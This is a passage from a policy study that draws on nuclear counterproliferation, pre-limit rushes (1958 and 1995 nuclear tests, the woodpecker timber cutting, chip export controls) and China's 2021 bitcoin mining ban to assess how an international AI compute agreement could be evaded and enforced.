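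Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 wartime and peacetime attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The wartime attacks were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important targets were. The peacetime attacks delayed the targeted countries' nuclear programs, but the effect was "rather modest".

Little evidence supports the result for peacetime. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Scholars still dispute the effect of the strike on Iraq. Two cases are too few for any statistical method to separate the effect of bombing from the particular circumstances of Iraq and Syria.

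The two researchers' explanation for these successes is more useful than the count. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place and relied on foreign suppliers, whom a strike can frighten away. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's program after 1981. By 2012 Iran had spread out its facilities, probably because it had learned from those strikes, and it needed less help from abroad. If so, bombing one country's reactor led another country to disperse its facilities, and a study that measures only the delay to the bombed program leaves out that drawback.

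Strikes are also hard to time. *Attacking the Atom* finds that the attacks that caused delay came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives them the least support. According to the Belfer Center's analysis of Osirak, bombing a research reactor in a country that is still learning may also have very different results from bombing a country that is mastering every stage of making nuclear fuel.

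*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a companion study by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They did not find that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. Attacks were more likely when a government believed its rival might use nuclear weapons or otherwise turn aggressive. This suggests that frightened governments will accept serious consequences to carry out a threat to bomb, which makes such threats more credible.

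In 2012 the same two researchers thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran twice, so the forecast was wrong. The theory behind it fits events rather better, because Israel and Iran exchanged direct fire in 2024, before the first attack.

Some supporters of the strikes on Iran say the strikes deter other countries from starting nuclear programs, an effect that no study of bombed countries could detect. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, an opinion piece, reports and disputes the strategist Matthew Kroenig's argument that leaders elsewhere must now expect a devastating confrontation with the United States if they start an illegal program. This argument applies Miller's reasoning about sanctions to bombing, and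 it could be right. Testing it would take years and require a way to distinguish leaders who gave up on a program from those who decided to hide one better.

### Narang on states that hide

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, asks how states pursue the bomb rather than why. He classified all known pursuers by strategy and tested the classification in detail on India. Hedgers assemble the pieces of a program without deciding to build a weapon. Sprinters build as fast as they can. Sheltered pursuers rely on a powerful ally that tolerates their program. Hiders, according to Narang's later book *Seeking the Bomb*, put secrecy ahead of speed and hope to present the world with a finished weapon.

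Fear of interference explains much of how states choose to pursue nuclear weapons. A state that has no protector and is too weak to race openly for a bomb must expect others to try to stop it, and Narang concludes that its only option is to hide its program. This is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that threats push programs into secrecy.

Hiding usually fails. In the MIT News interview *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, Narang counts at least 29 countries that made some effort toward nuclear weapons. Of these, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded. Six of the ten were sprinters (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India), three were sheltered states (Israel, Pakistan and North Korea), and one, South Africa, was a hider.

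These figures give a rough success rate for hiders. Nine countries tried and failed. If all nine were hiders, one hider in ten succeeded. If only the three failures that Narang names in the interview (Iraq, Libya and Syria) were hiders, one in four succeeded. The true rate under this scheme should lie between the two, although any count is imprecise because states can change strategy along the way.

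A low success rate doesn't prove that secrecy caused the other programs to fail. Iraq and Libya ran their programs badly, and both would probably have struggled in the open. No country with a sprinter's resources appears among the hiders, so the record offers little evidence about how a rich and technically advanced state would do if it hid, as China would be if it ran a hidden AI project.

The count also includes only the hiders we know about. South Africa built nuclear weapons in the 1980s, dismantled them, and publicly disclosed the program in 1993. American officials had suspected a program, and in 1981 Pik Botha, a South African minister, spoke to them of expanding nuclear "capacities", but the Americans had little solid information. A government that hid a small program, failed, and cleaned up afterwards might never appear in any dataset.

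Hiders may also accept poor odds because, Narang thinks, they often expect that discovery would end the program but leave them in power. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, but Bashar al-Assad ruled for another 17 years, until rebels overthrew him. In terms of the payoff model, Syria lost the capability but suffered little further penalty, and when P is that small, even a high chance of detection may not deter. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi fared much worse, though both fell years after their programs had ended.

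Narang's hedgers complicate Miller's result as well. Ten of the 29 countries made an effort but stopped short of trying for a bomb, and the interview lists Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Saudi Arabia among today's hedgers. Miller would count such countries as deterrence successes because they have no weapons program. But hedgers keep the means to start one quickly, so threats may have stopped them from building weapons without stopping them from preparing to.

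Narang tested the theory with a model that uses technical capability, domestic politics and strategic circumstances to predict which strategy a state will choose. It correctly predicts over 85 percent of the historical cases. That is impressive, but Narang designed the model with those cases in view, so it should fit them well. Its predictions for the next few countries that seek nuclear weapons will be a better test.

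### Attacks on programs that nobody can see

Hiding protects a program from attack only if others don't suspect it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) presents a formal model of what happens when others do suspect a program. One state can invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power, and its rival can go to war to prevent this. The weapons take time to produce, and the political scientist David Lake observes in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva that this delay gives the rival a window in which to attack.

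If a state's rival can see its every investment in weapons, there is peace. The state knows that the rival would attack before the weapons were ready, so it doesn't invest. If investments can go undetected, the state may be tempted to finish its weapons in secret. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a rival's bomb would do a government 100 units of harm, and a preventive war, which is certain to stop the program, would do it 20. War is worthwhile whenever the government thinks the chance of a hidden program is above 20 percent. The government initially puts that chance at 30 percent and sends in inspectors, who find nothing.

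- If inspectors would find half of all hidden programs, the chance that one exists falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18 percent, and the government holds back.
- If inspectors would find only one in ten, the chance falls to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.70), or about 28 percent, and the government attacks. Nearly three times in four it would be attacking a country that had no program.

The inspectors would have to find about 42 percent of hidden programs before a clean report prevented war. The payoff model in the first section had separate numbers for the chance of detection (d) and the chance that a compliant state suffers anyway (q). Here they are linked, because an innocent state cannot prove its innocence when detection is poor. Better inspection therefore makes hiding riskier and compliance safer.

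Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model proliferation over time. One state works on a bomb while another sees only part of its progress. Unless the two reach a deal, the watching state waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. When the program advances and when the watching state finds out depend on chance, so the same policy can end in a surprise bomb, a crisis over suspicions, or a mistaken war.

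Waiting makes sense for a government that hopes to avoid war altogether, but Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the strikes that caused delay came early. By the time the government is sure enough to attack, the target's program may have several sites and spare equipment in storage.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that, under the model, better intelligence, sabotage and the ability to strike can discourage some states from seeking a bomb and encourage others. Sabotage might encourage a state because it slows a program, so the state watching it feels less urgency to attack and starting a program becomes less dangerous.

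In a related model, Bas and Coe find that states can strike a deal early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. An early deal relies only on sanctions, while a late deal relies on the threat of immediate conflict and has to be more generous. A state that expects the better offer later will refuse the early one and keep building.

Mathematical models like these show what follows from their assumptions, but they don't measure how often it happens. Still, their logic seems likely to apply to AI, where a finished AI model is far easier to conceal than a reactor. Poor detection would therefore add to the danger of the clause in MIRI's draft treaty that allows action against imminent violations.

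### How much the small numbers can support

Narang counts only 19 countries that have tried to build a bomb, so Miller's 22 sanctions cases must include several rounds against the same country, or programs that Narang leaves out. Either way, they are not 22 independent trials. Even if they were, a 95 percent confidence interval around 3 in 22 would run from about 3 to 35 percent. For 1 hider in 10, it would run from below 1 to about 45 percent.

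The results also depend on how researchers classify disputable cases. Fuhrmann's review of Miller's book lists four countries that backed down under sanctions, but Miller counts three successes, and Iran backed down only temporarily. North Korea had Chinese protection, but it could also count as a hider if American officials were right that it had a secret enrichment program. Israel and Pakistan could also count as hiders because they concealed much of their work. The alternative counts below are illustrations, not published recodings.

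| Finding | Count used above | Alternative count |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions ended a running program | 3 of 22 (14%) | 4 of 22 (18%), with all four countries that Fuhrmann names |
| Hiders got the bomb | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 13 (31%), with sheltered states as hiders |
| Peacetime strikes caused delay | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2, if the Osirak strike hastened Iraq's program |

The low success rate of sanctions on running programs is the most robust finding. The rate is low under either count, and even at the top of the confidence interval, about two-thirds of such sanctions fail. The claim that credible threats deter dependent states from starting programs is less certain, because it relies on a statistical model and on one turning point in the 1970s. But it uses data from many more countries, and it still held when Miller added treaty membership. Disputes over exact dates also make little difference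 to it. For example, both proposed starting dates for South Korea's program fall before the American laws.

Reclassifying three countries triples the rate for hiders, so that rate should carry little weight by itself. The finding on peacetime strikes is even weaker, and the attacks on Iran will not quickly improve it. A researcher who added them would have to decide whether the June 2025 attacks were peacetime strikes or the start of a war, and whether to count the Israeli and American attacks as one or two. They would also need to know how long the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb, which outsiders can't judge while Iran's enriched uranium is unaccounted for.

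## Rushes to build before a limit takes effect

A state that expects a limit may rush to build or buy while it still legally can. The rush may leave it with capability that outlasts the limit, or it may only lead the state to do sooner what it would have done anyway. Past examples involve nuclear tests, timber and computer chips, and in most of them the builders feared losing an opportunity more than they feared punishment.

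### The nuclear tests of 1958

On August 22, 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. This left the weapons laboratories ten weeks to test before the suspension. *Operation Hardtack II, 1958* (Ponton, Rohrer and colleagues, 1982) lists 37 explosions in Nevada between September 12 and October 30, four of them on the final day. Bad weather delayed one more test past the midnight deadline, and the Americans cancelled it.

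| 1958 | US tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 2 | 15 |
| April to August | 37 | 0 |
| September | 9 | 2 |
| October | 29 | 17 |
| November and December | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 77 | 36 |

The Soviet Union twice rushed to test before a halt. It held ten tests between March 13 and March 22, announced its own halt on March 31, and resumed testing on September 30, complaining that the Americans and British had kept testing. Its last two tests came on November 1 and 3, after the deadline. Eisenhower said these tests released the United States from its promise, but he kept the halt anyway.

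Nobody had threatened either government with a penalty for testing later, so the deadline is the obvious explanation for the October tests. It explains less of the testing over the whole year. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the American total for the year, which exceeded the previous three years combined, partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. The Americans had also planned their large Pacific series, which ran from April to August, before Eisenhower made his offer.

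Much of what the laboratories learned in those weeks stayed useful. Of the 37 Nevada explosions, 18 were safety experiments, in which engineers set off part of a weapon's conventional explosive to see whether an accident could cause a nuclear blast. Thirteen of the 37 took place underground, and one aim of the series was to learn how to contain such explosions. That skill became more valuable after 1963, when a treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. The rush also made a full ban harder to negotiate. In January 1959 American officials told negotiators at the Geneva talks that recordings from Nevada showed that underground tests were harder to identify than experts had believed the previous summer.

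But the rush gave neither side a lasting lead. The halt held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later and carried out 96 tests in 1962. Once testing resumed, the laboratories could run any tests they had not fit into October 1958.

### French and Chinese tests before the test-ban treaty

In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that negotiators should finish a complete ban on nuclear tests by the end of 1996. China had never stopped testing, but France had not tested since 1991. In June 1995 France's new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight final tests and promised that France would then sign the test ban.

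| Tests per year | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

France held six of its eight planned nuclear tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped early amid worldwide protests. French officials wanted to check a new submarine warhead and collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. The results were worth having only because a ban was coming, after which the tests could not be repeated. The rush also helped the agreement. France signed the treaty in September 1996, ratified it in 1998 and dismantled its Pacific test site, steps its military might have resisted without the final tests.

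China's yearly nuclear test totals show no surge, though it is often mentioned alongside France. It tested about twice a year throughout the talks, set off its last explosion on July 29, 1996, and began a moratorium the next day. A state's last activity before a limit isn't a rush if the state was already working at the same pace. The deadline may still have influenced which warheads China tested, and it gave China a reason not to join the other nuclear powers' moratoriums sooner.

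### Landowners and the woodpecker

The test series involved a handful of governments, each with several motives, but economists have found a setting with far more decision-makers. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to harm a protected animal or damage the habitat it lives in, but they may lawfully destroy the habitat before the animal arrives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, so an owner who cuts the pines young will never have to protect the bird. Protecting a single colony could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

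In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether landowners in North Carolina acted on this incentive. They used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned pine plots, taken in 1984 and again in 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot. More colonies nearby meant a greater risk that the birds would move in. They compared plots, controlling for the trees' age, species and value, the quality of the land and the type of owner.

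For a 50-year-old stand with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, the estimated chance that the owner would cut it during those six years was 44.1 percent. The chance rose to 50.9 percent with 171 colonies, the average for the area with the most woodpeckers. Owners in that area also cut their trees about two and a half to three years younger than owners in areas with few of the birds. Lueck and Michael suspect that most owners changed nothing and a few changed a lot. For example, if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

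The study estimates that early cutting across the southern coastal plain removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of possible habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies. This is at most 1.6 percent of the region's suitable pine forest, but most of the loss was where the woodpeckers lived. The law also protected trees that already had woodpeckers in them, and nobody could measure how many owners would otherwise have cut those down. So the study shows that the rush happened, but not whether the birds would have been better off without the law.

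The design's main weakness is that plots with many woodpeckers nearby were concentrated in one area, the Sandhills. Owners there might have cut timber early for local reasons that the data missed, since the study used one set of timber prices for the whole region. Other evidence makes this less likely. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found more cutting, and more clear-cutting, near known or suspected woodpecker habitat. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* describes a North Carolina town that issued 368 tree-cutting permits within months, largely because owners feared federal rules.

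Cutting trees before a woodpecker moved in was legal, so owners who did it were avoiding the limit itself rather than fines or prison. They had no common deadline, because the limit applied to each owner only once a woodpecker arrived. A known delay before a limit takes effect can cause a much sharper rush. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report from 1999, when North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as in a normal year.

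Cutting early mostly meant that the owner received income sooner, but it deprived the woodpeckers of habitat for decades, because they need trees at least 30 years old to feed in and usually much older ones to nest in.

### What happened when the rule became milder

From 1992 the government required owners to protect less land. In 1995 it began the Safe Harbor program in the Sandhills. As News From The States explains, surveyors count the woodpeckers on a property when its owner joins, and the owner must maintain that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may remove their trees after giving 60 days' notice so that officials can try to move the birds.

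Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, repeated their analysis with a survey of 530 owners covering 1993 to 1997 and found little sign of early cutting. Going from few woodpeckers to many lowered the cutting age by about 0.7 years, compared with 2 years in a similar calculation for the 1980s. In their preferred models, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

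The rush may have vanished from the data because the later survey left out timber companies, rather than because of Safe Harbor. These companies owned 29 percent of the earlier plots, and Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found that industrial owners cut early in response to the woodpecker risk while other private owners did not.

A smaller result from the same survey is easier to interpret. Some landowners sold pine needles as garden mulch, a business that works well in the open forest that woodpeckers like. These owners did not cut their trees early, and may even have let them grow longer near the birds. They could obey the rule and still earn money from the land. An AI agreement that lets companies keep running existing models on monitored chips gives them a similar way to comply and still earn money.

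### Chinese purchases before chip controls

Since 2022, the United States and its allies have repeatedly tightened controls on selling China advanced AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside their processors, and the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for those machines.

The Dutch government announced in March 2023 that it would restrict exports of ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. The rule took effect in September, but ASML could keep shipping under existing licenses until the end of the year. That December, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier.

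| Sales to China | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | €2.9 billion | €7.3 billion | €10.2 billion |
| Share of ASML's total sales | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| Nvidia | $5.8 billion | $10.3 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's total sales | 21% | 17% | 13% |

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its 2022 column runs to January 2023, and so on. Its figures include Hong Kong.

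The deadline explains only part of the rise in ASML's sales. ASML said that most of its Chinese shipments in 2023 filled orders from 2022 or earlier, which it could deliver because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were older types that the new rule didn't cover. Sales rose again in 2024, after the deadline, whereas a pure rush would have been followed by a slump. The December peak looks like a response to the deadline, but the growth over three years looks more like a Chinese effort to build up chipmaking in case the rules tightened further.

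Nvidia's sales figures are even harder to interpret because companies worldwide were buying AI chips. Its sales in China tripled, but its sales elsewhere grew faster. Orders are better evidence of a rush. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. Most of that was for delivery in 2024. In October 2023 the United States banned the chips these companies had ordered, with 30 days' notice, and a week later made the ban immediate.

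The Chinese firms tried again with the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the new rules, and reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. In April the United States began requiring licenses for the H20 without notice. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of them that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion loss, mostly on stock it could no longer sell. The government reversed the decision that summer. The sudden rule had blocked many of the deliveries, but much of the cost fell on Nvidia, an American company.

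Buyers had more time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling it because they expected American controls, and that China had provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The United States announced the controls on December 2 and enforced them from December 31. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks. That would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI processors, which use eight stacks each.

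How long such purchases matter depends on what the buyer bought. Buyers use up a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it mainly postpones the shortage. AI chips last for several years of heavy use. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which the United States had banned from export to China in October 2023. Lithography machines can work for decades and help China make more of its own chips, so they add the most lasting capability of the three.

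A series of limits caused this rush. China faced no punishment for buying chips, but each new rule gave its companies more reason to expect another. By 2024 they were stockpiling goods before anyone had announced a control on them.

### Chips hidden before an AI agreement begins

An AI agreement would give every company with a data center more warning than any export rule, because governments would negotiate it in public for months or years. Most of the chips these companies bought in advance would be visible, in large buildings that use a lot of power. The danger comes from the few chips that owners buy and set aside before anyone starts counting them.

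Chips that customers already own are the main gap in chip tracking. Most advanced chips come from a small number of factories, so inspectors can follow new ones from the production line. Chips already sold may have passed through resellers and shell companies, and nobody has a full list of them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if the old stock soon becomes a negligible share of the total.

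By a rough calculation, 1,000 hidden H100s would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training in MIRI's draft treaty. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second and that training achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, as it typically does. The chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. If the world had ten million H100s, inspectors could find 99.99 percent of them and still miss the 1,000 needed.

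Hidden chips could also become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If secret research kept up that pace, 1,000 chips could do after two years what 9,000 could do at the start. The draft restricts AI research partly for this reason. But breakdowns would reduce a hidden cluster's capacity, because its owner can't easily buy replacements.

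Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but could appear as more governments realize how superintelligence would affect the balance of power. They also expect the United States and China to each assume the other is hiding chips. A rush to buy chips before a limit takes effect would deepen this suspicion even if both sides were honest, because inspectors would have millions more recent purchases to trace. In the earlier model of preventive attack, poor detection endangers innocent states as well as guilty ones.

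Stronger enforcement can make the rush bigger, because companies don't hurry to beat a rule they expect everyone to ignore. If a coalition makes clear that it will destroy forbidden clusters, chips bought before the deadline become more valuable to anyone who thinks they can hide them. The coalition could weaken this incentive by also punishing owners who don't declare their chips.

### Remedies and what they cost

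| Remedy | How it reduces a rush | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice | Leaves little time to buy | Hard to combine with open negotiation; sellers and lawful users lose money |
| Back-dated baseline | Chips bought after a past date earn no allowance | Penalizes purchases that were legal; makes secret buying more attractive |
| Interim freeze | Stops new purchases or construction during talks | Can cause a rush of its own; costly if talks drag on |
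| Early registration | Records chips before owners have strong reasons to hide them | Exposes business secrets and possible targets |
| Staged entry | Builds trust and inspection skills before the strict limits | Warns everyone of the next stage |

Short notice has worked best for export controls because one government can write such rules in private. The American controls of October 2022 took effect within two weeks of publication, whereas the Dutch gave more than nine months' warning and saw a surge in the final month. The United States and China could negotiate an agreement in secret and bring it into force the day they announced it, but their legislatures and allies would have had no say. Even then, companies might guess that a limit was coming. The HBM stockpile was already large when Washington published the rule.

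With a back-dated baseline, negotiators would announce that the treaty will count each country's chips as of a past date. Owners would have to surrender any chips they bought later, or at least could not use them to claim a larger share of permitted computing. This removes the reason to buy openly. A past date matters most if the treaty bases allowances on current holdings, since a future date would then reward whoever bought the most. But the rule can't be applied to chips that inspectors never find, so it relies on sales records from Nvidia, its resellers and cloud companies.

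The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing was an interim freeze while diplomats worked on a treaty. It is encouraging that it lasted almost three years without a formal agreement. But the laboratories rushed to test before the freeze began, just as they would have before a treaty, and the Soviet Union used the pause to prepare the large test series that ended it. A freeze on AI chips would also need to define clearly which chips it covers, because the H800 and the H20 show how quickly a manufacturer can design a chip just below a limit.

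Registering chips early addresses this gap most directly. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development, before they decide whether to use it. A chip register could be part of it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, starting the register a year earlier halves the number of chips sold without a record. The register would also help enforce export controls, so governments could start it before they agree on any halt.

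Owners might still anticipate restrictions, as the landowners did when woodpeckers nested nearby, especially since Barnett and Scher openly favor an eventual halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration could be enough, because some owners would refuse and rivals wouldn't trust the rest. A register could depend less on owners' cooperation if chipmakers had to report every sale and buyers had to report every transfer. Inspectors could then ask each owner to account for particular serial numbers. Governments would have to keep the chips' locations secret from potential attackers.

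The draft's staged approach could ease or worsen a rush, depending on the order of the stages. Its opening transparency stage is the right start if it includes a compulsory count of chips. If that stage consists only of talks and declarations, owners get years of warning and no one records what they buy. The safer sequence is to require sales reports first, then set the baseline at a date those reports already cover, and only then announce when the training limits will begin.

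## China's bitcoin mining ban and where the machines went

When a limit takes effect in one country, owners can move their machines to a country without one. The best-measured example is bitcoin mining, which China banned in 2021. Nearly half of the world's mining took place in China that spring. China's reported share fell to zero by July, then rose to more than a fifth by September.

Bitcoin miners run computers that guess answers to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds a batch of transactions to bitcoin's public record and receives new coins. The hashrate is the speed of guessing, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. Like AI training, mining needs specialized chips and a lot of electricity.

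### How China enforced the ban

In May 2021 a committee of China's State Council, or cabinet, called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, citing financial risk. Provincial governments then acted against miners. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) describes a region that opened a platform for the public to report miners and, days later, proposed tough penalties. In June Sichuan, a center of mining because of its cheap hydropower, listed 26 suspected projects for closure, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

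A national notice published that September cited saving energy and cutting carbon emissions as the main reasons for its restrictions. The notice prohibited new mining projects, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made the ban on new projects part of how Beijing assesses local governments, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Some of those governments had previously offered miners tax breaks and cheap power.

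The national planning agency then considered punitive prices for miners who used household electricity (Ouyang, 2021, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*). In 2022 Shanghai's economic commission told data-center operators to inspect their own sites and sign pledges not to mine. Operators that broke the pledge would pay more for electricity and lose standing in the city's credit system. Chinese courts also refused to enforce mining contracts.

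Miners could still ship their machines abroad. In the earlier payoff model, a state had three options, but a company has a fourth, which is to leave. A harsher penalty at home makes leaving more attractive than hiding, but it doesn't make closing down more attractive than leaving.

### The fall and the reported return

| Share of world mining | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
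| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 27.7% | About 16% or more |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 1.6% |

The figures up to 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research center at the University of Cambridge. The 2026 figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. The two sources use different methods.

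China's share of global bitcoin mining was already shrinking before the ban. It fell by almost 30 percentage points between September 2019 and April 2021, while the shares of the United States and Kazakhstan grew (Rauchs 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). Many miners were also used to moving, because every year they trucked their machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower there was cheapest. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent.

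After the ban, the worldwide hashrate fell by 38 percent in June 2021 (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). As miners set up abroad, it nearly regained its old level by December and set a record in February 2022. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s the following January.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that Chinese mining rose from zero in August 2021 to 30.5 EH/s in September. The researchers took this as strong evidence of underground mining by miners using off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. But they doubted that anyone could build or find that many hidden sites in a month.

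### Disguised locations

Cambridge's researchers estimate where the machines are from data supplied by mining pools, not by observing the machines directly. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share out the coins. A pool can see the internet address from which each member connects, and a few pools give Cambridge the totals for each country. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, these pools covered 32 to 38 percent of world mining. The researchers assume the rest is distributed in the same way.

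A miner can hide its location from this method by connecting through a proxy, a server that passes on traffic under its own address. In August 2021 Germany and Ireland together appeared to host 9 percent of world mining, though the researchers know of no significant mining in either. Miners normally prefer a nearby server because a slow connection costs them income. The researchers think many Chinese miners switched to foreign proxies when China banned mining, then grew more confident and went back to Chinese ones. If so, their mining disappeared from China's recorded share and came back without any machines moving.

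Proxies can't explain most of the fall, because the worldwide hashrate is calculated from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, wherever they are. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) puts China's share in May 2021 at 44 percent of the total, or 70.9 EH/s. If miners elsewhere did not cut back, a 38 percent drop in the total means that at least six-sevenths of China's capacity switched off in June, and at most a seventh kept running behind proxies.

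Proxies account for much more of the return. From August to September, the worldwide total implied by Cambridge's shares rose by about 16 EH/s, but reported mining in China rose by 30.5 EH/s, so reported mining elsewhere must have fallen by about 14.5 EH/s. American mining alone seems to have dropped from 43 to 38 EH/s during a boom. Most likely, nearly half of the returning Chinese capacity had already been running in August under foreign addresses. Changes in the sample of pools could also explain part of the shift.

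### Closed, moved or hidden

The same figures allow a rough estimate of what had become of China's 70.9 EH/s by September 2021:

- **Hidden in China:** about 43 percent, if all the mining reported there that month used machines from before the ban.
- **Moved abroad:** between 11 and 23 percent. Mining outside China had grown by 16 EH/s since May, but about half of that would have come from new American machines if the United States had simply kept up its earlier pace.
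- **Switched off:** between 34 and 46 percent, including machines in storage or on ships.

Some Chinese miners were probably still using foreign proxies, which would make the share of machines hidden in China larger and the share moved abroad smaller. Any new machines installed in China would make the hidden share smaller.

By January 2022 reported mining in China had reached about 40 EH/s, or 56 percent of its level before the ban. So at most 44 percent could have moved abroad or closed for good, unless some of the 40 EH/s came from new machines. Mining abroad had by then grown by far more than the capacity China had lost, so in principle all the remaining machines could have moved there. But manufacturers were also shipping new machines, and no public data separate these from machines moved from China. The number of machines the ban permanently retired is therefore unknown and could be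 small.

Even at September's 30 EH/s, hidden mining with the machines of the time would have drawn roughly one to two gigawatts, about the output of one or two large nuclear reactors. China's government controls the grid and had ordered its officials to look for miners, yet many miners kept operating. Some local officials may have tolerated them because mining brought in money.

### Chinese mining since 2022

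Hashrate Index estimates mining by country from pool data, sales of mining machines and the spread of mining software (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*). It put China at 145 EH/s in late 2025, or 14.1 percent of the total (*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025). By mid-2026 the estimate had fallen to about 115 EH/s (Philpot, *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2026).

By these estimates, China was mining faster five years after the ban than before it. Newer machines need much less electricity for each guess, so Chinese miners probably use less power than they did in 2021. Their share of world mining has fallen by almost three-quarters since April 2021. The ban ended China's lead in mining and may have eliminated much of the energy use that worried the government.

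Much of the hidden mining may be in Xinjiang, a huge, thinly populated region with plentiful energy. In TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025), industry sources describe brokers shipping large batches of machines there. Anonymous social media posts claimed that police had raided mining farms in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but nobody has confirmed this. Philpot attributes the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, though low bitcoin prices were also pushing miners out of business in most countries then.

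### Kazakhstan's change of mind

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with China. Bitcoin mining there peaked at 27.3 EH/s in October 2021, and then repeated power cuts forced miners to stop. In January 2022 the government shut down the internet for a week during political unrest. It also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. As TRT World's *US eclipses China as global hub for Bitcoin mining* (2021) noted, higher taxes were already on the way before the worst power shortages.

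Kazakhstan's restrictions continued for years. Philpot lists electricity rationing, a rule that made miners sell their coins through the country's financial center, and raids on illegal operators. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had about 15 EH/s and had fallen out of the top ten. A recent decree offers miners tax exemptions and the use of gas power, so the policy may be shifting back in miners' favor.

Kazakhstan's experience suggests that a host country may turn miners away once mining hurts its own citizens. Miners could still move their machines to the United States, the Gulf states, Paraguay or Ethiopia.

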